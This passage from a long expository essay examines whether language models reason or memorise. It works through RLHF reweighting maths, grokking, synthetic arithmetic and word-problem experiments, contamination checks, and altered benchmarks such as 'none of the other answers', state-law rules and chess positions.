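|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 18.4 |
| One in a million million | 27.6 | 32.2 |

The gap $\Delta$ depends on how often raters prefer the right answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if they prefer it a fraction $q$ of the time, a perfectly fitted reward model has $\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Raters who pick the right answer 73% of the time give a gap of about 1, and raising its probability from 0.1% to 50% then requires a $\beta$ of about 0.145. At 55% the gap is only 0.2, but a $\beta$ of about 0.03 produces the same increase. Raters can thus be quite unreliable and still be useful, as long as they prefer the right answer more than half the time. If they cannot tell right from wrong, $\Delta$ is 0 and the odds don't change. If they prefer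 a fluent mistake, training makes the model worse. With $\Delta/\beta$ at −2, the probability of a right answer falls from 50% to 12%.

### Does reweighting mean that nothing new can appear?

The RLHF formula multiplies the base model's probabilities and cannot raise a zero, so in one sense RLHF only reshuffles what the model could already do. But a language model gives every token some probability, and hence every possible text, including proofs that nobody has written yet. The formula can therefore make any answer likely, though some answers would need an absurdly large $\Delta/\beta$. For example, a particular text of 20 tokens, with each token chosen uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, has a probability of 1 in $10^{100}$ and would need a $\Delta/\beta$ of 230.

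In practice, reinforcement learning runs into an obstacle earlier. It scores only answers the model has written, so a right answer has to turn up before it can be rewarded. If the model has a 0.1% chance of answering a question correctly, a batch of 64 answers has about a 6% chance of containing a right one. At one in a million, training would almost certainly produce only wrong answers to that question. The model might still improve on it indirectly, because it uses the same weights for every prompt, and a habit rewarded on easy questions can spread to hard ones. The derivation doesn't cover this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

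Training in stages can also change the odds greatly, even when the gap $\Delta$ is modest. If the improved model becomes the new starting point and the penalty is measured from there, the next round multiplies the odds again. After $k$ rounds the factor is $e^{k\Delta/\beta}$.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training texts showed the calculation bit by bit, and the rest gave only the answer. The networks learned to produce both styles in about the same proportions. They were right when they wrote out the calculation and guessed when they answered directly, so their overall accuracy was 62.5%. When they always had to produce the most probable next token, they gave only the answer and scored 50%, even after about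 ten million examples. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers then raised their accuracy to 100% almost immediately.

The simplest method Tsilivis and colleagues used keeps the network's correct answers and trains on those. Long answers, which include the working, are nearly always correct, and short ones are correct half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a long answer. The network's most probable output becomes a long answer once the share of long answers passes about one third. One round raises the share from 25% to 40%. If only 0.1% of the training texts had included the working, nine rounds would be enough to pass one third. Tsilivis and colleagues proved for a simplified model that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the share of texts with working.

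This was only reweighting, but it turned a network that was guessing into one that was always right, so reweighting alone can greatly improve a network's accuracy. The improvement depended on having the working in the pre-training data. When reinforcement learning started before the network had learned from that working, the network sometimes failed to learn parity at all.

The reward here was an automatic check, as in RLVR. How far RLVR takes large models beyond their base models is a separate, disputed question. A human rater who cannot compute parity but likes to see the working would also push the network towards long answers, and so towards correct ones. The conclusion that nothing improves when $\Delta$ is 0 holds for two answers that look equally good. If correct answers tend to have a visible feature that raters like, RLHF can raise accuracy without anyone checking the answers, but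 it can just as easily lower accuracy if the feature raters like is confidence.

Finally, developers usually stop training before the model reaches $p^*$. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. The penalty can bring a higher score from the reward model for the same distance, but no more of what the reward model is supposed to measure. Stopping early may be a good thing, because dividing by a small $\beta$ magnifies the reward model's errors along with what it gets right. With $\beta$ at 0.05, overrating a wrong answer by half a point multiplies its odds by about 22,000.

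## Experiments that train models on fully known data

Few people know whether the baker's problem, or something close to it, was in a commercial model's training text. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by training a network only on data they generate themselves. They can then prove that a test case was never in the data and state exactly how it differs from the cases that were. But the networks are usually small and the tasks artificial. These experiments do not test RLHF, so they are evidence about what a model can learn from data alone, with or without written working.

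### Filling the gaps in a table

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. Suppose a network trains on 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and is tested on the rest. If it has only memorised its training pairs, it can only guess and scores just under 1%. If it has also learned that $a + b$ equals $b + a$, it can answer the test pairs whose reverse was in the training set, which raises its score to about 31%. A network that has learned the rule for modular addition scores 100%.

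Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic results. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. On division modulo 97, with half the table as training data, a network got almost all its training pairs right within 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps it was still doing little better than guessing on the pairs left out of training. It then began to improve, and after about a million steps it was nearly perfect on those too. If the experiment had stopped at 50,000 steps, the results would have suggested that the network could only memorise.

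Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking". The delay grows quickly as the amount of data shrinks. On one task, when the network had between 25% and 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data increased the typical delay by 40–50%. The networks never learned some rules. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, they only memorised the training examples, even with 95% of the table, though longer training might have changed that.

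A perfect score on the missing pairs shows that a network has found some rule, but not which one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule for a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs. The network goes round a circle:

1. It turns each number $a$ into a point on a circle, at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. It stores the point as a sine and a cosine.
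2. It combines the points for $a$ and $b$ with the school identity $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$ and the matching one for sines. This gives the point at the angle $w(a+b)$. Going past a full turn does the "modulo" part for free.
3. It gives every candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

With a single circle, the best wrong candidate would score 0.998, nearly as high as the correct one. The network therefore uses five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. A wrong answer that scores well on one circle usually scores badly on another.

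Nanda and colleagues checked that the network depends on this trigonometric method, which was not in its training data. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies from its output, and its predictions improved slightly when they removed everything else.

They also tracked how the method developed during training. The network memorised its training pairs during the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the circular method, while its score on the missing pairs stayed low. It then lost the memorised answers, and its score on the missing pairs rose sharply. The main cause of this change was weight decay, a part of the training algorithm that keeps pulling all the weights towards zero. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the rule does, so the network eventually keeps only the rule. This fully worked-out case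 supports the argument that training leads to a rule because a rule takes less space than a table.

But the outcome depends on the training setup. Nanda and colleagues' networks never made the switch without weight decay or a similar pressure, although Power and colleagues' division network did so without weight decay. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that other training settings had produced different internal circuits for the same task.

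*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer multiplies modulo a prime by using logarithms to turn the problem into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. This is a real algorithm, but it covers only a fixed, finite table. A network that has learned addition modulo 113 has no symbol for 114 and no method for adding ordinary numbers of any length.

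### Longer problems than any in the training data

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a more demanding kind of generalisation. They wrote a program that generates school-level word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom of several schools. The sentences come in random order, most quantities depend on others, and some are irrelevant to the question. Each solution calculates the necessary quantities one at a time. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the calculations easy, so the difficulty lies in the logic.

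Two precautions ensure that the model can't solve test problems by recalling solutions from training. In the harder version, training problems need at most 21 operations, while the longest test problems need 28 to 32. The program also strips the names and numbers from each solution to get a template, and uses different templates for training and testing. There are at least 90 trillion templates for problems with 21 operations, far more than a network with about 100 million weights could store.

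A 12-layer GPT-2-type network trained only on these problems and their solutions correctly solved 99.5% of new problems with 21 operations, 96% of those with 28 and 84% of those with 32. A solution counted as correct only if every step was correct. Solving new problems this accurately goes well beyond reciting memorized text or filling in templates.

The network still had not learned a procedure that works equally well at any length. If the error rate per operation had been the same as in the 21-operation problems, accuracy at 32 operations would have been about 99%. It was actually 84%, which implies an error rate per operation about 20 times higher. Something other than the arithmetic must therefore become harder as problems get longer.

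The network may plan its solutions before writing them. Suppose a problem says that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. The shortest solution never computes E, and the network almost always wrote the shortest solution. To do so, it has to determine which quantities it needs before it writes the first line. Ye and colleagues tested for this by freezing the network and training a very simple classifier, called a probe, to read from its internal activity whether a quantity was necessary. At the end of the question, before any of the solution was written, the probe identified the necessary quantities with 99.6% accuracy on 21-operation problems and 95.5% on 32-operation problems.

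A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so the network's errors are better evidence of what it uses than the probe's accuracy is. On a set of reworked questions, the network sometimes computed a quantity it did not need. In roughly four fifths of those cases on the harder problems, the probe had already classified that quantity as necessary, so the mistake was usually present before the network began to write.

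This kind of planning needs many layers, as the theory of circuits would suggest. A wide 4-layer network got 27% of the 32-operation problems right, while a 20-layer network with about half as many weights got 87%. Ye and colleagues add that the network would need fewer layers if the training solutions also spelled out the planning.

In this experiment, the network learned multi-step problem solving from next-token prediction alone, without an outside program or rewards for correct answers. However, it wrote out its calculations and did only the planning silently. No training example had shown it how to plan.

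### Multiplication, and "no matter how much data"

Marcus argued in the subtitle of a 2023 essay that language models cannot truly understand multiplication "no matter how much data you train them on". His evidence was that the arithmetic network MathGLM became less accurate as the numbers grew longer. Quadrupling its weights raised its accuracy on five-digit products only from 83% to 85%. He pointed out that a pocket calculator gets 100% with no training. In the early 1990s, he and Steven Pinker had similarly argued that children learn the past tense "sang" by similarity but "walked" by a rule, and that the neural networks of the time could not acquire that rule.

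Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave stronger evidence for his side in *Faith and Fate*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering most pairs of numbers up to sizes such as three digits by three. The model was almost perfect on held-out pairs of the same sizes but failed on larger numbers, even when it was trained on written-out long multiplication. They did not control GPT-3's original training text, but any extra multiplication problems it saw there could hardly explain its failure.

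Dziri and colleagues found that the model relied partly on shortcuts it had learned. For example, the last digit of 47,323 × 19,223 is 9 because 3 × 3 = 9. The leading digits give a rough idea of how the product begins, though here 47 × 19 = 893 suggests a first digit of 8 when it is actually 9. The model also did better when a problem's intermediate calculations had appeared often in training. The training examples that showed working included no four-digit by two-digit products. On such products, 82% of the model's correct answers followed working that contained a mistake. The model had probably seen many of these products during pre-training and recalled the answers.

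They also gave a general argument for why models fail on long problems. If each step fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$ and the model never recovers from a mistake, the chance of getting $n$ steps right is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With a 1% error rate, the chance of getting 100 steps right is about 37%. The same argument applies to a person doing long multiplication by hand. It is much weaker if the model can check its work and correct mistakes.

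Dziri and colleagues kept training for 420,000 steps, at a cost of $50,000, and saw no improvement on larger numbers. But that was only 60 passes through the data, against about 10,000 in the addition experiment, so the rule might still have appeared later, as it did in the modular tables. The tests also differed. In the modular tables, delayed generalisation only had to fill gaps between numbers in the training examples, whereas here the test numbers were larger than any the network was trained on.

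In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) changed the training data instead of adding more. They used GPT-2 Small, an old model with 117 million weights. For 12 × 34, the model first learned to write the partial products, 48 + 360, and then the answer, 408. All the numbers were written backwards, units first, which makes carrying easier. The team then deleted the working from the training examples one symbol at a time, starting with the first and retraining after each deletion, until the model had to go straight from the question to 408. An earlier method, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a model to imitate the internal states of another that wrote out its steps. That method raised the accuracy of the somewhat larger GPT-2 Medium from 2% to 96% on multiplying two five-digit numbers.

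GPT-2 Small learned to multiply from examples whose written working was gradually removed during training. It then got 99% of nine-digit by nine-digit products exactly right without writing any steps. With ordinary training on questions and answers, it got none right. There are about $8 \times 10^{17}$ such products, and the training set held 808,000, about one in a trillion, so neither memorisation nor looking up a similar pair can explain the 99% score. With eleven-digit numbers, the model learned to do only part of the working without writing it down, and still had to write the rest.

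Why does ordinary training fail when the same network is clearly able to multiply? Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared a successful network with a failed one, using four-digit numbers and only two layers. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, so that $a_0$ is the units digit of the first number. Digit $k$ of the product is then

$$c_k = (s_k + r_{k-1}) \bmod 10, \qquad s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

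where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the digit before. The units digit needs one small product, $a_0 b_0$. The fourth digit from the right needs four, and its carry depends on six more.

The network trained on questions and answers quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest. It never learned the four in between. Small corrections to its weights had led it to a point where no further small correction helped, even though a much better solution existed. A 12-layer network got stuck the same way. In the network trained with vanishing steps, the first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at various positions in the text. The second layer collected the results needed for each digit of the answer.

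Bai and colleagues tested their diagnosis by adding a second training target. The network had to predict the answer and also encode the running sum, $s_k + r_{k-1}$, in its internal activity at each digit. With this added target, the same two-layer design reached 99% accuracy without any written steps at any stage of training.

| Network | Training | Test problems | Exactly right, without written steps |
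|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (Deng and colleagues) | 808,000 questions with answers | 4 × 4 digits | 29% |
| GPT-2 Small | 808,000 questions with answers | 9 × 9 digits | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small | The same, with working gradually removed | 9 × 9 digits | 99% |
| Two layers (Bai and colleagues) | 80,800 questions with answers | 4 × 4 digits | about 1% |
| Two layers | The same, with working gradually removed | 4 × 4 digits | 100% |
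| Two layers | Questions and answers, plus the running sum as a hidden target | 4 × 4 digits | 99% |

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes part of the diagnosis, attributing the difficulty to writing digits in a single line, which puts related digits far apart. On a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 weights is enough. But a person chose that grid with the algorithm in mind, so much of the thinking came before the training. The result shows how much the representation matters, though it doesn't show what a language model would learn from ordinary text.

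Taken literally, Marcus's claim is false. A small network can learn to multiply nine-digit numbers from a tiny fraction of the possible cases, without a reward for correct answers, and can then answer without a calculator or written working. His claim is closer to true for data that contain only questions and answers, which teach multiplication very inefficiently. This agrees with the theoretical results on learning with and without intermediate steps.

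His deeper objection still holds in a narrower form. Deng and colleagues tested their network on numbers of the same length as in training, so they didn't show that it had a procedure for numbers of any length. Its 99% accuracy is also below a calculator's 100%. And ordinary web text doesn't come in successive versions that each show a little less of the working. Deng and colleagues used the usual next-token loss throughout, so formally the network learned from data alone, but they designed those data around a known algorithm.

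### Facts and operations that fail to combine

Many everyday questions require a model to combine two facts it learned separately, rather than follow one long procedure as in multiplication. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with invented facts. They taught models that Russ is married to Hay and, in separate documents, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Then they asked where Russ's spouse was born. Models can answer some two-step questions about real people immediately, but the answer may already be in their training text. Because Russ is invented, no existing text says where his spouse was born.

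The team trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on 693 such chains, with 30 phrasings of each question. For 450 of the chains, the training data included the two-step question and its answer, to teach the models the task. On the other 243, all four models could recall the individual facts, and they did well on the two-step questions when they could write out the first step. When they had to answer immediately, they scored no better than chance.

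A plausible explanation is that the layers storing the two facts are in the wrong order. If the model finds Hay in layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10, the forward pass is already beyond the layer that holds the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues therefore forced Llama to store the first fact in early layers and the second in later ones, but this did not help. Neither did an extra training target that pushed the model to represent Hay internally, although a similar target had been enough to fix multiplication.

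The models did succeed in other conditions. Llama scored above chance when the two facts appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt. It also scored above chance when only the first fact was invented. After training on the fact that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes immediately name the creator of her favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly, and no shortcut could have produced those answers. It recalled the invented fact over 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time, so it combined them in perhaps a third of the cases where it could recall both.

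Balesni and colleagues suspect that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to output "Hay" in a form that it cannot use as the input to another look-up. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then processes it like any other word. It remains unclear why one real fact makes such a difference. Pre-training may store facts differently from later training, but Balesni and colleagues note that this would not explain how a model can combine one fact of each kind. When both facts are newly learned, writing out the steps does seem to let the model do something that the training data did not teach it to do without writing.

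Models can also fail when they write out intermediate steps. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on strings of letters and two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In each problem, the network must apply two operations in a row, writing the intermediate string before the final one.

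A network was trained to apply two operations in a row, each changing either a string's letters or their order. The training data included letters-then-letters, letters-then-order and order-then-letters, and the network got everything right on these combinations. Its accuracy fell to 0.01% on order-then-order, which was not in the training data, even though it got the intermediate string right every time.

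In another test, a network that had been trained only to change a string's letters and then their order had to change the order first. Both sequences turn APPLE into CCYRN. The network always got the final string right, but its written steps were always wrong because they followed the sequence it had learned. Networks trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to make four.

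An early version of the study described language models as "not principled reasoners but rather sophisticated simulators of reasoning-like text", according to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*. The experiments are sound, but this conclusion is much too strong. A network that has seen only three combinations can do just as well by learning three fixed routines as by learning to combine operations in general. Ye and colleagues' network saw too many different templates for fixed routines to work, and it could handle longer problems. The contrast suggests that the variety of the training data matters a good deal, though the two studies also differ in other ways. Zhao and colleagues also found that a network quickly learned a new combination after they added a tiny number of the missing cases, about 15 examples in 100,000, so it must already have learned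 most of what it needed.

They also give a theorem in support of their view. If the loss on any example lies between 0 and $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on test cases, $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ the average loss on $n$ training examples, and $\Delta$ the distance between the two distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. This is only an upper limit on the loss. When the test cases are all of a new kind, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit is at least $2B$, which is useless, because the loss can never exceed $B$ anyway. The theorem is therefore compatible with complete failure on new combinations and equally with complete success. Ye and colleagues' 28-operation problems also had no overlap with the training data, and their network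 solved 96% of them.

### How far small models tell us about large ones

If a two-layer transformer learns to multiply, then it is false that transformers can't, whatever their size. A failure in a small network shows less, because a larger network or more varied data might have succeeded. Even a success shows only that this kind of training can produce the ability, not that a commercial model has learned it from web text.

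The conditions for delayed generalisation were unusual. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on 30% of all possible cases, thousands of times each, whereas a language model is trained on a tiny share of all possible sentences, most of them only a few times. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay on images, language and molecules, and removed it on arithmetic tables. The delay therefore seems to depend on how the network is set up rather than being a necessary part of learning a rule. The circular representation of numbers does seem to carry over to large language models. Bai and colleagues cite evidence that these models also use it for addition, alongside evidence that they rely on rougher rules of thumb.

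Ye and colleagues are cautious about extending their results to models like GPT-4. In 2024, GPT-4 could not solve even their 11-operation problems from a few examples. They noticed that it made the same kinds of mistake as their small networks, such as computing quantities it didn't need or trying to compute ones it couldn't work out yet. This suggests that the mistakes may have the same cause, but they could not probe GPT-4 to check.

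Zhao and colleagues trained networks ranging from 62,000 to 3 billion weights, and all behaved similarly. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B showed the same trends when trained further on the letter puzzles. Size alone, at least up to that point, did not fix the problem. However, a few new facts or puzzles added to a finished model may not connect with the rest of its knowledge the way things learned in pre-training do. Balesni and colleagues found that models could not silently combine two invented facts, but could when one of the facts was real. Testing only pairs of invented facts would have led them to conclude wrongly that language models cannot combine two facts silently.

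## Tests that alter familiar problems or pose new ones

An experimenter who cannot see a commercial model's training text can still change the test problems. For example, a familiar problem might ask how many rolls a baker has left after filling 7 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 30. If the baker instead sells all but 30, the wording barely changes, but the answer changes from 54 to 30. A model that recalls the familiar problem will probably still answer 54. The experimenter can also keep the arithmetic and change the words, by asking about a florist who fills 7 buckets with 12 tulips each and sends 30 to a wedding. A model that works out its answers should get every version right.

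The size of the change a model can handle is a clue to what it has learned. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation narrowly, as almost word-for-word retrieval that works only when a problem's surface has changed slightly, if at all. A correct answer about the florist would rule out memorisation in this sense, but filling in a template would explain the answer as well as arithmetic would. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, treat memorisation as the extreme case of matching a problem to a familiar template. They think it is too coarse to describe newer models as either memorising or reasoning.

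A drop in accuracy is informative only if the altered problem is no harder than the original. This is difficult to ensure, and most disputes over these tests are about whether the experimenters succeeded.

### Contamination

Most well-known tests are public, so contamination is a common worry. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, describe how test questions get into training data. Web crawlers may pick up the test files themselves, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Exercises written for post-training may closely resemble the test, and some developers add test questions on purpose to raise their models' scores. Deleting exact copies does not solve the problem, because paraphrases remain.

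If the training data are open, researchers can search them for the test questions. Otherwise they can search the web for long runs of the same words, but a match shows only that a question was available, not that a model learned it. They can also look at a model's probabilities, since a model that has memorised a passage assigns unusually high probabilities to the words that come next. A cleverer method is to hide one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and ask the model to restore it. A wrong answer could be almost anything, so a model that reproduces the original wording has probably seen the question. Reddy M and Karmakar also hid single words in the questions, but they compared the results with random guesses from the whole vocabulary. This baseline is far too low, because anyone who reads English can often guess a missing word.

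A simpler check is to compare results on old and new editions of the same exam. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on the 2025 edition. The older questions had more time to spread online, so contamination of the models' training data is a plausible explanation.

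OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, contains a similar comparison on ExploitBench, which measures how often a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original set and 39.0% on vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so contamination need not explain the whole difference. The 39.0% is a better measure of what Astra can do without recall, because those vulnerabilities were probably too recent to be in its training data.

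### From school mathematics to people in a queue

The first altered tests to attract wide attention used GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems. In 2024 a team at Scale AI wrote roughly a thousand new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k. Some models did noticeably worse on them, but the leading models of the time did not. Researchers at Apple made GSM-Symbolic in the same year by changing the names and numbers in existing problems. Bloomberg Law's *If LLMs Can’t Do Formal Reasoning, Lawyers Should Be Wary* (2024) gives an example in which Emily's 4 apples might become John's 7. A change of names would not affect a learned rule for multiplication. Yet accuracy fell, and it fell further when the researchers inserted irrelevant details, as Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) recount in *None of the Others*.

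Those results are for models from 2024. Jiang and Zhai (2026) ran a similar test on newer models in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their problems describe people in a line through shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then ask whether one person is in front of another. Each problem has a second version in which some statements are reversed, so "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy". Both versions have the same yes-or-no answer.

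GPT-4.1 got both versions right in 97% of cases with 4 people and in 57% with 1,024. GPT-5.4, a reasoning model from 2026, did much better when it could reason at length. On lines of 4 to 1,024 people, it averaged 99.9% on the original wording and 99.4% on the changed wording. With reasoning switched off, it averaged 77% and 83%. At 2,048 people, it scored 94% and 65% even with high reasoning effort, compared with 50% for random guessing.

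Rewording therefore did almost no harm to GPT-5.4's performance over a very wide range of lengths, then harmed it greatly. This pattern is hard to explain as either recall or a perfectly reliable rule. Jiang and Zhai also point out a shortcut. The question always concerns the two people at the ends of the line, and the person at the front is never behind anybody, so a single statement can settle it. A model that fails may reason correctly but have trouble finding one sentence among two thousand. Jiang and Zhai also changed the way they presented the problems when the line reached 2,048 people, so length may not be the only cause.

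What GPT-4.1 had learned about order also depended on the words used to describe it. Its accuracy on the original versions fell from 93% to 71% when "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind". It answered "yes" to 78% of the left-right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half of them.

### Removing the right answer

Sánchez Salido and colleagues wanted an alteration that works in any subject. They replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct option. They reasoned that the new answer has no link to the words of the question, so a model cannot reach it through a remembered association. They tried this on more than 13,000 questions from MMLU, a public test covering 57 subjects, and on 950 unpublished questions from Spanish university entrance exams.

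Every one of their 16 models lost accuracy. The average loss was 57% of the original score on MMLU and 50% on the private exams, with a range from 10% to 93%. These are some of their results on the English versions:

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | Private exams, original | Private exams, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
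| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% | 75% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

Random guessing among four options would score 25% on average, so GPT-3.5, which scored 9%, must have been avoiding the right option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that exams often include "none of the others" as a wrong answer, and that models learn to reject it from their training text.

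The test does show that many models chose the best-looking option without checking whether it was true. It is weaker evidence about whether they were reasoning or relying on memory. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and the options are Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "none of the other answers". Someone who remembers Canberra gets this right with hardly any reasoning, while someone who only vaguely recognises Canberra when they see it gets the original question right and the altered one wrong. So the alteration separates firm knowledge from recognition at least as much as it separates reasoning from recall.

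The larger loss on the public test fits with contamination, but the two sets also differ in subject and level. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026), a summary of the published version, reports that models scored slightly better on the private questions than on the public ones, which would be unexpected if exposure were driving the scores. It also reports that size predicted robustness poorly, while models trained specifically for reasoning lost much less. Among the 70-billion-parameter models in the table, for example, the DeepSeek model lost 17% of its MMLU score and Llama 3 lost 62%.

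### Rules that contradict the training text

American law offers a natural experiment because states often have different rules on the same legal question. California, for instance, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, while most states enforce reasonable ones. Rules that most states share should appear often in training text, minority rules less often, and rules that no state has adopted hardly at all.

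In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, Doyle and Tucker gave models a rule and a short set of facts and asked for the result. The rules, which differ between states, concerned damages, hearsay evidence and agreements not to compete, with 8 to 12 sets of facts for each subject. They wrote the facts so that the outcome depended on which rule applied. A model that reads the rule and applies it should do equally well in every case.

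Doyle and Tucker found that models were most accurate with majority rules, less accurate with invented rules, and least accurate with minority rules. If only familiarity mattered, the invented rules would have come last. Doyle and Tucker suggest that a common rule interferes with a rarer one that contradicts it. This is plausible, but the invented rules also contradict the common ones, so interference alone does not explain why models did better with them than with minority rules. Perhaps legal writing usually discusses a minority rule next to the majority rule, which would lead models to associate the two. The sample is also small. With 12 cases in a subject, one extra mistake changes a model's score in that subject by about 8 points.

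Atomic chess creates the same kind of conflict. It uses the pieces and notation of ordinary chess, but every capture sets off an explosion that removes adjacent pieces. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions in which the best ordinary move is a terrible mistake under atomic rules. Although the prompt stated the atomic rules, the models' moves reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much as in the same positions under ordinary rules.

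The models were using the stated rules to some extent, since they played much worse when Co and Konuganti left the rules out, and more reasoning effort narrowed the gap. But in some chains of thought, a model correctly worked out that a move would be disastrous and then played it. This error would be strange for a reasoner, but it is easy to explain if the ordinary best move remains very probable regardless of the preceding text. Co and Konuganti selected positions where habit and rules conflict, and the effect did not appear in an unselected sample, so we can infer little from the results about how often models make this mistake in general.

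### Chess positions from familiar to random

One can also keep the rules of chess and change only how familiar the position is. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, collected 500 positions of each of these kinds:

- Familiar positions, which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
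- Unplayed positions, which came from ten random legal moves by each side and were not in the database.
- Scattered positions, with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side placed at random on the board.

Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to name the best move. A chess program then measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns.

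At their lowest reasoning settings, all the models got worse as the positions became stranger. Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of familiar positions, 8% of unplayed ones and 52% of scattered ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2%, 17% and 72%. Nearly half of Claude's illegal moves were answers in faulty notation, but the pattern held when the team used a second notation. When the team excluded illegal moves, the GPT models at these settings played scattered positions no better than a program that picks legal moves at random.

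The illegal moves are the best evidence here, as Pleiss and colleagues say. A knight moves the same way wherever it stands, so a model that had fully learned the rule should not break it more often in an odd position. Another possible explanation is that the models misread the board. The team gave them each position only as a compressed line of letters and digits, and did not try other ways of describing it.

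The figures for move quality are harder to interpret, because strange positions may be more difficult. GPT-5's average loss was about 16 times as high in scattered positions as in familiar ones. Lc0, a specialised chess network that learned only by playing against itself, never made an illegal move, but its average loss also varied by a factor of about 14 across the three kinds of position, from 4 centipawns to 54.

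With moderate reasoning effort, GPT-5's average loss fell from about 50 centipawns to 12 in familiar positions and from about 850 to 299 in scattered ones. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that chains of thought mainly amplify memorisation. They note that the ratio of scattered to familiar losses rose to 25, and that each thousand tokens of reasoning improved results by 23% in familiar positions but only 4% in scattered ones.

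Neither figure supports such a strong conclusion. In absolute terms, reasoning helped far more in the scattered positions. The per-token comparison is also unfair, because GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 tokens for a familiar position and 17,000 for a scattered one. Improvement is capped at 100%, so even perfect play in the scattered positions would have scored under 6% per thousand tokens.

### Apple's puzzles

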